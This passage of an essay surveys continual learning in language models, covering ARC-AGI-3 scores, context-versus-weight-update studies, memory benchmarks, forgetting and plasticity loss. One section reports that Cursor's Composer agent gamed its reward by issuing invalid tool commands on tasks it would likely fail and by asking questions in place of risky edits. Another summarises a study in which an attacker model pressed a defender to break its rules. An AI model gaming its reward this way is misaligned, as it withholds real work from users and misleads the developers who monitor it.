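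The evidence strongly suggests that the models' weights did not change during the tests. The foundation tests models through the same general-purpose interface that other developers use, and the two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. OpenAI likewise attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement to two settings that control its context. A company could secretly update a model during a test, but the results can be explained without that.

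In two other projects, the researchers say they left the weights unchanged during play. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness called Schema that has a model write each game's rules as a program and test them against its observations, without changing the model's weights. Schema scored about 99% on the public games with two Claude models. This score is somewhat inflated because when the first model scored below 80 on a game, they replayed it with the second and kept the better result. The public games are also the easier ones, and harness designers can study them in advance.

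*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) provides the clearest evidence from the competition. Its system trains no weights on the test games. Each agent tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts, which remain available after its context window fills up. The system scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. It ran a compressed version of an open model for nine hours on a single graphics card, with no internet access. One of Frieder's submissions switched to different weights after six hours, but those weights came from RL on play outside the test games.

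A fixed-weight model may still owe much of its success to RL before release. Developers can generate huge numbers of practice puzzles that resemble a benchmark, and *ARC-AGI-3* gives evidence that leading models had trained on material from the foundation's earlier tests. When Google's Gemini 3 attempted an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, it used the correct colour for each number, although nobody had told it which colour each number stood for or named the test. The hidden ARC-AGI-3 games make it much harder to memorise answers, but practice on similar games could have taught Astra how to explore and take notes. If so, Astra learned how to learn a game before release, then learned each game's rules in context.

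At least for short games, this weakens the fourth premise of Byrnes's argument, that a frozen model has to reproduce an RL agent's long series of weight changes. It doesn't refute his broader claim about new understanding, because the games use only simple ideas the model already has, such as rotation and matching.

### Results in November and December 2026

Other companies soon reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, all from November. The foundation doesn't name the harness in that list. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got its perfect score with the Provider Adapter, and gives scores with the standard harness for three leading models.

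| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With the standard harness, Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points. Models are getting better at deciding what to write down, but their notes still don't work as well as a preserved record of their reasoning. The ability is also far from universal, as xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10.05% in September and an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%.

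The competition is harder in one respect, because entrants' systems have to run offline on limited hardware and so can't use the largest commercial models. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with 72.56%, according to results the foundation released on December 4. Nobody won the $700,000 Grand Prize, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* reserves for the first eligible agent to score 100%.

Tufa Labs won the 2025 preview with StochasticGoose, which learned by updating its weights. By June 2026, the company had switched to The Duck, an agent in which an open language model with 27 billion weights played by writing and running Python code. ARC Prize does not describe any training during play. Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools lowered the model's performance, and that the gains came from better base models and from showing the model the game as an image as well as text.

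The research paper that won first prize was also about memory. Alexis Fox, who had helped build the Duke harness, and her co-authors gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, and let it search that record with code. The model therefore didn't have to decide in advance which details would matter.

### What the games leave out

ARC Prize says that Astra's result is a major milestone but does not show that Astra is an AGI. The games have a "tightly bounded scope and format", and their rules and goals are deterministic and closed-ended. The same action in the same state always has the same result, so one observation can be enough to establish a rule, whereas a laboratory researcher may have to repeat an experiment many times before trusting the result. Each game also has a definite win, which the player has to discover, but in open-ended research nobody has decided in advance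 what would count as success.

The games are also short, because the designers wanted people to be able to finish each one in about 20 minutes. The results are therefore little evidence of whether a fixed-weight model would keep improving through months of work. A model that can reason from a full record of one game might still struggle with the records of a thousand.

The results also don't show whether weight updates would have helped. StochasticGoose and Astra differ in size, training, knowledge and almost everything else, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of updating. On the foundation's older puzzles, which give a few examples of a rule and require one answer, test-time training was part of the winning method in 2025, when a model with 4 billion weights scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Updates may therefore be useful for small models even if the largest ones don't need them.

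The foundation is working on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will include tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. These tasks would test something closer to the ability that Byrnes thinks a fixed-weight model lacks.

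## Learning from repeated tasks: context compared with weight updates

In November 2026, Mirtaheri and colleagues, most of them at Apple, compared how one model did on the same tasks with and without weight updates, a comparison the game results don't provide. They used Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model with about 9 billion weights, and turned off its extended reasoning.

### A controlled comparison on 109 tasks

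The tasks come from four existing benchmarks, and each group shares one environment. In 22 tasks, the agent fixes reported bugs in xarray, a Python library for scientific data. In 21, it works with files in a set of simulated everyday apps. Another 22 take place in a text-based laboratory, where it measures a temperature or a melting point. In the other 44, it repairs faulty queries to a financial database. What the agent learns about the code or the database in one task can help it with the next.

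The agent gets the tasks one at a time, and the researchers ran each sequence in five random orders. The agent makes 16 separate attempts at each new task, and its score is the share that succeed. It learns from the task only after those attempts, using them and 16 more that aren't scored, so each score depends on what it learned from earlier tasks. The agent has no teacher and no example answers to copy.

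One way the agent could learn was through context. The harness placed up to about 76,000 tokens of complete records of earlier attempts, including the feedback, before the new task. It didn't summarise or search them. The best version kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding records when the space was full.

The agent could also learn through its weights, using GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common form of reinforcement learning (RL) for language models. The model makes k attempts at the same task. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward r minus the average reward of the group:

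A_i = r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_k) / k

Suppose there are four attempts and only the first succeeds, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, which gives the first attempt an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others −0.25. The group's average does the job that the baseline did in the example of the two buttons. (The original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would turn these numbers into 1.73 and −0.58, but Mirtaheri and colleagues left that step out.)

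Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempt more likely and the tokens in the failed ones less likely. To stop one lucky attempt from moving the weights too far, GRPO takes the ratio ρ of each token's new probability to its old one and maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.28) × A),

where clip holds ρ between 0.8 and 1.28. If a token in the successful attempt had a probability of 0.20, raising it past 0.256 brings no further benefit. For a token in a failed attempt, the limit is a fall to 0.16. When all the attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

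| Average success | Code library | Everyday apps | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| RL alone | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Best context policy | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Same policy with RL | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Context raised the mean by about 21 points, while RL alone raised it by about 8. Both methods learned from the same number of attempts, but the study did not match their total compute.

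Some of the advantage of context probably comes from near-duplicate tasks. The 21 app tasks are seven templates with three variants each, so a record of one variant is close to a solution for the next. But performance also improved a great deal on the code and laboratory tasks, and the code tasks are separate real bugs.

Combining the two gave the highest mean, but the last 2.2 points are not very certain, because the standard errors of the two means are 1.0 and 1.3 and adding RL slightly lowered the results on the apps. RL also raised the mean under all four context policies in the study, which is better evidence for it. It helped most under the weakest policy, which kept failed attempts as well as successes. There it raised the mean from 43.5% to 49.8% and improved the result in all 20 pairings of environment and task order. But keeping only the successes raised the mean almost as much,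 to 49.4%, without any training. A developer with a poor memory system might therefore gain as much from improving the memory as from updating the weights.

Mirtaheri and colleagues also tried SDPO, a form of self-distillation. It trains the model to match the predictions it would make if it could see a successful attempt at the same task or feedback on its own failed attempt. SDPO alone lowered the mean to 27.1%, and it had mixed effects when combined with context.

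### Less exploration, but also less checking

The agents' action logs help explain why the combination worked. With past attempts in its context, the agent spent less time exploring its environment. It searched the code and surveyed the laboratory less often, and it almost stopped looking up how the apps worked. Its attempts were shorter, and it ran out of turns less often.

But it also skipped steps it still needed. In the database tasks, it increasingly submitted a repair without first running any queries to check whether the repair worked. It had learned from the old records to go straight to an answer, which is fine when the relevant facts stay the same but risky when the answer depends on details of the new task.

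In one of the app tasks, the agent must split last month's electricity bill equally among four people and request each roommate's share. In an attempt with context alone, the agent correctly read the bill as $119 but requested $31.25 from each roommate instead of $29.75, then submitted. It may have copied the $31.25 from another variant of the task, since that would be the right share of a $125 bill. In an attempt with context and RL, the agent calculated 119 / 4, sent the requests, read them back and then submitted. All 16 attempts with context and RL succeeded on this task, compared with 10 of 16 with context alone.

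The pattern held more widely. After RL, the agent still made few unnecessary lookups, but it queried the database more often, reran tests after editing code, and inspected its laboratory samples during experiments. GRPO can have this effect because it reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including the checks.

It is uncertain whether the extra checks caused the extra successes. In one database task, the agents with no adaptation and those with RL alone ran queries in all 16 attempts but failed every time, because the grader required the rows to be in an order the task hadn't specified.

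The updated weights held something that the context didn't. At the end of one run on the code library, Mirtaheri and colleagues retested the combined agent on tasks it had already seen, with and without its new weights and saved records. It solved 43.8% with both, 32.1% with the new weights alone, and 23.6% with the records and the original weights.

Checking one's work is a general habit, though, and a developer could train it before release. If a model already checked its answers when it had old records in its context, RL during use might add much less. Some evidence points against this, because the trained weights gave mixed results when moved to a different environment. But those weights were trained on about twenty to forty tasks in a single environment, while RL before release can cover a huge variety of tasks and environments.

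### An attacker that adapts

In June 2026, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues found the opposite ranking in *CLaaS*. They trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen model, the defender, to follow the rules in its instructions while another model, the attacker, tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacker changed its approach as the defender improved. The defender met 100 scenarios in five blocks of 20, and after each block the researchers tested it on all five.

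| Method | Success on blocks not yet seen | Final success on all blocks |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 27.2% |
| Examples in context | 28.3% | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 49.0% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 75.2% |

REINFORCE++ and PPO are both forms of RL. The final column includes scenarios that the model had trained on, so the column for unseen blocks is a better test of learning. In that column too, every method that changed the weights did better than context, and SDPO did more than twice as well. With context, the model was slightly worse at the end than with no adaptation.

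The difference probably depends on what the agent has to learn. To fix an xarray bug, the agent needs information, such as where a function is and how the tests run, which it can find in an old record. The defender already has its rules but breaks them under pressure. Records of earlier attacks are of limited help when the attacker tries something else, whereas training can change how readily the model breaks its rules. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

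The studies also differed in how many attempts they allowed. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave their agent 32 attempts at each task, each in a fresh copy of the environment. Fallah and colleagues allowed one attempt per scenario, because an agent in real use usually can't undo an action, such as sending a payment request to the wrong person, and try again. Having only one attempt rules out GRPO, which needs a group of attempts to compare. Their system instead stored each conversation and reused it for up to 50 weight updates with SDPO, or 25 with the other methods.

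SDPO was the best method in one study and the worst in the other, so weight updates are too broad a category to judge as a whole. The same applies to context. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that the choice of which records to keep made a difference of six points by itself. A better selection of examples might also have helped the defender, though reaching 75% would have required an enormous improvement.

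### New subjects, changed facts and noisy signals

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, from July 2026, compares eight update methods across four kinds of change. Most of its tests use the same Qwen model that Fallah and colleagues trained. The model learns in stages, and after each stage the researchers test it on that stage and the others to see what it has forgotten and what carries forward.

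| What changes | Test | Best results | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Using tools, then finance, then biology | Self-distillation ended at or above its starting score on all three | An automatically improved prompt gained almost 40% in finance and lost nearly all of it after biology |
| Some facts | Wikipedia facts that changed between November 2025 and February 2026 | The improved prompt learned the most new facts; GRPO learned some with less damage | Scores on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 with the prompt and from about 0.30 to 0.15 with self-distillation |
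| A noisy trend | Whether a company's shares rise in the 30 days after its annual report | Self-distillation reached about 62% on later years | The prompt and GRPO both got worse on later years |
| The agent's own past actions | Chains of linked steps in an email app | A written playbook raised success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5% | Success was close to zero on ten-step chains |

No method did well in every setting. With GRPO, the model could learn a changed fact because the reward for a right answer was clear. But share prices are mostly noise, so there GRPO reinforced guesses that were right by chance. Self-distillation keeps each new version of the model close to the previous one, which preserved old skills when the subject changed but made the method bad at replacing outdated facts.

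The study concludes that prompts alone are insufficient in most of these settings, which call for "actual learning". This is too strong for the Wikipedia test. The best score on the new facts was 0.24 out of 1, so no method learned them well. None of the eight methods let the model search the current Wikipedia, as a deployed system normally would, and search would probably have beaten them all. The result for the sequence of subjects is more convincing, because a skill such as answering finance questions is harder to look up.

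In the email test, an 8-billion-parameter model went from 0% to 40% on three-step chains after its weights were updated to imitate a stronger agent's successful work. The gain is large, but the model wasn't learning from its own experience.

### Fixed weights and a store of corrections

*Learning on the Job* tests learning from notes alone, on 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. The agent can search about 700 policy documents, and it attempts every task four times, with all the other tasks in between. After each conversation, it writes a short rule to a separate memory. In one condition, it learns only whether it succeeded. In another, it also sees the correct sequence of actions after a failed attempt.

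Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts with the documents alone, 10.3% when it also learned from verdicts, and 17.0% when it learned from corrections. Claude Sonnet 5, a much stronger model, went from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections. By its fourth attempt it solved 48 of the 97 tasks, compared with 26 on its first.

The rules helped when the same situation came up again, but not when the agent met a new task. Its first attempts at the last tasks were no better than those of an agent without memory, even though its memory already held rules from most of the others. This is useful at a bank, where customers bring the same problems every day, but it is a narrower gain than Mirtaheri and colleagues measured, since their agent was scored only on tasks it had never seen. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, who wrote the study, work for the company that makes the memory system, and they ran each condition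 only once.

The notes also worked in a different model, which is the most interesting result for a developer who plans to replace theirs. Mistral Large reached 28.9% with the rules saved by Claude Sonnet 5, better than it did with its own. Claude Sonnet 5 also improved, to 31.4%, with the weaker model's rules. An agent that stores its experience as text can therefore keep it when a new model version arrives, but adapted weights can't be moved this way because they fit only the network they were trained on.

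### Leading models with memory alone

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) tested larger commercial models on work in six fields, including forecasting disease outbreaks, predicting furniture sales and playing poker against an opponent with exploitable habits. In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews stored under obscure names. Prices are in cents for electronics and dollars for everything else. Halfway through, someone reorganises the database, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

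The benchmark measures gain, which is how much of the possible improvement an agent gets from experience:

gain = (average score with experience − average score without) / (maximum score − average score without)

If the maximum score is 1, and an agent scores 0.40 when it starts each question afresh and 0.55 when it remembers the earlier ones, its gain is 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the largest gain, 25.4% with its whole history in context, but gained 18.2% when it had to keep a notepad. ACE, a more elaborate system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost the most, at $62.80 per run. As in ARC-AGI-3, models did better with a full record than with their own notes.

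Plain context does not beat every dedicated memory system, although Asawa and colleagues conclude that it beats such systems. With GPT-5.4, full context gained 20.1% and Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, gained 20.2%. Both figures have large uncertainty.

Even the best agent missed about three-quarters of the available improvement. Agents often kept a wrong early belief after feedback contradicted it. In the medical task, which requires combining studies that define their variables differently, hardly any system learned anything. These results show a weakness in learning from context, but no weight-update method was tested, so it is unknown whether one would have done better. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. In late November, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed the same 12 systems, none newer than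 Claude Opus 4.7.

### From forty tasks to months of work

The studies that compare context with weight updates mostly used models of 8 or 9 billion weights. With a leading model, context would probably do better relative to weight updates, because larger models usually learn more from what they read and developers now train them to use long records and notes. Qwen3.5-9B's small context allowance also limited some of its gains from context. In the code library, when the harness dropped the oldest records to make room, only about six of the 21 earlier tasks were still in the context at the end. A million-token window would hold roughly 85 tasks of the same length.

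Longer work favors weight updates, because experience keeps growing while the context window doesn't. The database sequence was the longest of the four, and it was the only one in which RL alone matched context. Mirtaheri and colleagues also tested a second code library with 32 tasks and a second database with 64, in a single order each. Both sequences were longer than their counterparts in the main experiment. Adding RL to context gained 6.4 points on the code and 4.3 on the database, compared with 4.2 and 3.6 in the main experiment. These results are consistent with weight updates becoming more useful as work gets longer, but the differences are too small for single runs to be conclusive.

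An agent with months of experience also has to choose which memories to read, and bad choices can make it perform worse than it would with no memory. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), a code-repair agent that used one memory for every kind of task did slightly worse than one that never updated its memory. Storing lessons by task type and retrieving only the matching ones raised the agent's average score from 0.713 to 0.816 in one controlled comparison.

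How much memory seems to help depends on how the tasks are related. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on programming, online research and reasoning, comparing sequences designed so that later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or methods from earlier ones with ordinary sequences that offer no such guarantee. The designed sequences showed clear differences between memory systems, while the ordinary ones showed little gain and sometimes harm. *ContinualSkillBench* links 100 subtasks in each of five fields, in order of difficulty, and finds that working through them in sequence usually helps, by amounts that vary widely between models and fields. Research is closer to the designed sequences because later results build on earlier ones, but nobody arranges a research programme to ensure that earlier work will be reusable.

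Very few tests cover longer periods. *SCLATE* (2026) provides a simulated clock that lets agents work through days or weeks of sessions with their usual harness and memory. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) is closer to actual research. It provides a series of machine-learning projects in which the agent forms hypotheses, runs experiments and chooses a final solution, so researchers can measure whether work on one project improves results on the next.

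Almost every gain from weight updates in these studies also depended on a grader that could score each attempt within minutes or hours. An agent can save a puzzling observation in its notes before its value is clear, but RL can't train on it until something supplies a reward, which may take months in a long research programme.

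## Updating a deployed model: what works and what goes wrong

Learning after deployment is easiest when rewards arrive quickly, as they do for Cursor from the programmers who use its editor. Its code-completion model, Tab, predicts what a programmer will do next and suggests it, and the programmer can press the Tab key to accept. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, which gives Cursor a large record of which suggestions people accept.

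### Rewards from programmers' reactions

In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, described how Cursor turns this record into a reward. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

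0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore gains by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and for chances to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

After this training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% larger share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted roughly as many suggestions as before for the same number of requests, so Tab had mainly learned when to show nothing. A separate filter might have achieved much of this without changing the model's weights. In 2022 GitHub Copilot, a competing product, used a filter that scored each possible suggestion on 11 features and hid those scoring below 15%.

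Cursor began using the same approach for its programming agent, Composer, in March 2026. Developers can simulate a computer accurately for practice tasks but can't simulate the user nearly as well, and live training avoids this problem. Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. Jackson and colleagues report that the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3%. These are modest improvements in work that Composer could already do. Cursor didn't test whether better notes or instructions would have achieved as much.

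Composer also learned to game the reward. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the agent issued an invalid command to a tool, such as the tool for reading files. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

A second case was harder to spot. Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it hadn't written couldn't lower its reward. The option of holding back for zero reward is useful in Tab, where a bad suggestion distracts the user, but an agent needs to attempt difficult edits. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

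Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch with real users, because people complain when their work doesn't get done, whereas a simulated test only records a higher score. This is true of failures that people notice, but an edit with a subtle bug that nobody notices stays in the code and counts as a success.

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Khurram Javed accepts both Cursor models as examples of continual learning but calls the method inefficient. Each update averages over thousands of users, so one person can't teach the model something specific without competing with everybody else. The averaging is used because users' reactions are noisy and small batches would teach the model very little.

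### Turning lessons into weights

Many deployed agents get no numerical reward, only text such as an error message. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) uses that text to update the model's weights in two stages.

In the first stage, the model reads records of its own attempts and writes general lessons, adding to the list after each record. The second stage is self-distillation, as in SDPO. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, has the lessons in its context, and the student learns to make similar choices without them. The updated model then goes back into use and collects new records, and the two stages repeat.

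The training minimises the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the student would step into a hole with probability 0.5, while the teacher, which has read a lesson about holes, would do so with probability 0.1. The divergence is

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) = 0.51,

and it falls to zero as the student's probability approaches 0.1. The student then avoids the hole without having to read the lesson.

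Dong and colleagues tested the method on two small text games with the rules removed. In *Frozen Lake*, the player crosses a 3 × 3 grid with two holes. In *Sokoban*, the player pushes one box to a target on a 6 × 6 grid.

| Game, model and material | Success without it | With it in the context | After training it into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frozen Lake*, 1.7 billion weights, lessons | 7.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
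| *Sokoban*, 4 billion weights, lessons | 7.5% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| *Sokoban*, 4 billion weights, raw records | 7.5% | 10.9% | 7.8% |

Training on the lessons worked better than reading them, perhaps because the student practised on many games that hadn't contributed to the lessons. The smaller model also gained more from its own lessons than from a larger model's. Raw records helped much less, although the commercial models in *Continual Learning Bench* gained more from a full history than from their own notes. Small models may be worse at picking out the useful parts of a long record.

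Success rose further when the researchers repeated the cycle. By the third round, the 1.7-billion-weight model's responses in *Frozen Lake* were about 30% shorter. Its score on a separate instruction-following test stayed close to the original.

None of these systems clearly gained a new kind of ability. Tab and Composer got better at programming tasks they already performed. The Microsoft models came closer, because they learned rules that nobody had given them. However, both games are well known, and the better model still failed more than two-thirds of the time.

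The method suggests a way to test Steven Byrnes's claim that new understanding has to build up in the weights. The teacher can pass on only lessons that it can already use in its context. But after an update, the model might understand a lesson that was too hard for it before, and the next round could build on that. A few rounds of a simple grid game are not enough to show whether this would lead to new concepts.

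### How an update damages another skill

Catastrophic forgetting can happen even in a model with two weights. Suppose a model's answer is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it has learned to answer 2 for the input (1, 1), with both weights at 1. It now has to learn to answer 3 for the input (1, 0).

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Answer to the old question (correct: 2) | Answer to the new question (correct: 3) |
|---|---|---|
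| (1, 1), before the update | 2 | 1 |
| (3, 1), after training on the new question | 4 | 3 |
| (3, −1), after training on both | 2 | 3 |

The new question involves only w₁, so the update raises w₁ from 1 to 3 and makes the old answer wrong. The model can fit both answers, but the new training contains no information about the old one. Replay adds that information by mixing in old examples.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a language model with 2 million weights. They taught it to add three-digit numbers, then to reverse digits, sort them and do a second kind of addition. With ordinary training, the model forgot the earlier tasks each time it learned a new one. To prevent this, they froze a copy of the model before each new task and had the copy generate examples of the old tasks to mix into the training. The forgetting disappeared,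 although they had stored no old data.

The method also worked on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion weights. When Marek and colleagues trained it to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, it forgot some of its general knowledge. They then prompted the model with only a start-of-document marker, and it produced text resembling its pre-training data. A KL penalty for changing its predictions on this text almost eliminated the forgetting.

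Adapters, small sets of weights added to a model, offer only limited protection against forgetting. A developer can always remove an adapter trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and recover the old model, but while the adapter is in place, it affects old skills as well as new ones. In the two-weight example, an adapter that could change only w₁ would never reach (3, −1), so it would have to sacrifice one answer for the other. In a test on mathematical text, Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less than full training and forgot more. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) likewise rejects the common belief that adapters largely avoid forgetting, and finds that replay with a KL penalty works for them too.

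Replay suits large models because it changes only the training data. An older method protects the weights that matter most to earlier skills, but *MSSR* (2026) points out that this requires reliably estimating the importance of billions of weights. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes using replay to adapt Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, with a mixture of new data, some of the model's original post-training data and fresh text generated by the unmodified model.

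The training method also affects how much a model forgets. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning (RL) preserved old abilities much better than training on example answers, at similar performance on the new task. RL works with answers the model already gives some of the time, so it tends to keep the model close to the original, whereas training on example answers can move it much further away. This is encouraging for online RL, though many small changes can still add up to a large one.

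Replay can't add capacity to a full network. Marek and colleagues trained models with 6 million weights on English and some Spanish, then trained them further on Spanish. A model first trained on 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without losing English, but one first trained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. Larger models have more capacity, but developers often train small, cheap models on enormous amounts of text, and those may be the hardest to keep updating.

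### When a network stops being able to learn

A network can remember what it needs and still become bad at learning new things. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, tested this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024) by training networks for far longer than usual.

Their main test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. A network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 pictures and was tested on 200 others. It then moved on to another pair. The tasks didn't get harder on average, so falling scores would mean the network was losing its ability to learn. Well-tuned networks scored up to 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

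In a second test, a network learned to recognise 100 kinds of object, five at a time, while continuing to practise the old ones. Earlier learning helped at first, but after 40 kinds the network fell behind one trained from scratch, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

The results were worse in RL. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk with PPO, a standard RL method, while the floor's friction changed every 2 million steps. It learned well until the first change and then did worse and worse. Even with constant friction, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed every time. Most of the network's units had become almost inactive.

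Continual backpropagation is the remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose. It adds a small amount of replacement to ordinary training, in these steps:

1. Update the weights in the usual way.
2. Estimate how useful each unit is. Multiply the size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights, and keep a running average. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2 and −0.4 contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 at that step.
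3. Set aside units that are too new to judge. In the ImageNet test, a unit was safe for its first 100 updates.
4. Multiply the number of remaining units by the replacement rate, and add the result to a running count. Whenever the count passes 1, replace the least useful unit.
5. Give the new unit random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. It has no effect at first, but training can give it a role.

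At a replacement rate of 0.0001 per step, a layer of 1,000 units replaces one unit about every ten steps. Dohare and colleagues used a lower rate in the 100-object test, where a layer of 512 units replaced one about every 200 steps. The method removed the loss of plasticity in that test and kept networks learning through 5,000 ImageNet tasks. In the robot tests, they combined it with a small penalty on large weights. That penalty alone preserved learning on ImageNet, so replacing units isn't always necessary.

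These networks were small compared with language models. Dohare and colleagues said a systematic study of large language models was impossible because a single training run could cost millions of dollars.

### Is forgetting "totally curable"?

Sutton bases his claim that forgetting is "totally curable" on combining continual backpropagation with OaK's learned step sizes. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change only the right weights.

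The two-weight example shows why he might need both. A tiny step size for w₁ would protect the old answer but also stop the model from learning the new one. A new unit that responded to (1, 0) but not to (1, 1) could hold the new answer without changing the old one.

The *Nature* paper is not evidence that this cures forgetting, because it measured whether networks could learn new tasks, and in the 100-object test they kept training on the old material. Sutton and Javed also describe a system they haven't built yet. Javed said developers would have to train a new model from scratch rather than apply the algorithms to an existing one, because the network has to learn its step sizes along with everything else.

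Tests on language models are starting to fill the gap. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese, then discarded the copy. Training on the other languages helped most models at first, but all eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese. The decline began after the first cycle in the smallest model and after the seventh in a model with 83 million weights. Three small models also declined when trained on all eight languages mixed together, so sudden switches between languages aren't the only cause.

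The number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline followed

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269,

where P is the number of weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. Doubling the size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion weights, the formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens. This fits earlier work in which models of that size became harder to adapt after more than 2 trillion. For 7 billion weights it gives about 9 trillion tokens, and for 100 billion about 81 trillion. The last figure is a guess, since it concerns a model over 300 times larger than any in the experiment. If it is roughly right, a leading model could learn for a long time before plasticity became a problem, but a system meant to learn indefinitely would still need a remedy.

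Starting again is a poor remedy for a damaged network. *FIRE* (2026) found that resetting all of a language model's weights before further pre-training gave worse results than continuing from the damaged weights. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest continual backpropagation and other possible remedies, but didn't test any of them.

Putting recent examples in a model's context may also help. In *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) gave small transformers the last 100 examples to read before each prediction, while also training their weights. The transformers kept improving over thousands of tasks, while ordinary networks got worse. Wang and colleagues suspect that the transformers learned a general way to use the examples, so they didn't have to relearn each task in their weights. This works when 100 examples are enough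 to define the task, but a model would need far more than that to learn Vietnamese.

Opinions differ on how serious forgetting remains. Transformer reports that it is no less inevitable in modern language models than in the tiny networks of 35 years ago. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues, in effect, that developers train language models in several very different stages, which wouldn't work if each stage destroyed the one before. It also notes that the knowledge behind a lost skill often survives in the network, and that a little retraining of the final layers can recover it. The experiments mostly support this more hopeful view, showing that forgetting is treatable when the developer can use replay and the model has spare capacity. Sutton makes the stronger claim that a model could learn from one stream of experience without replay. No one has demonstrated this at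 the scale of a large language model, though Oak Lab is trying to.

Even if both problems were solved, a model's old learning might not speed up new learning. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts usually picks up the next one faster. According to the essay, this kind of transfer is the weakest part of continual learning in language models. Replay keeps old skills intact, but it doesn't make the model use them to understand something new.

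### Testing a model that keeps changing

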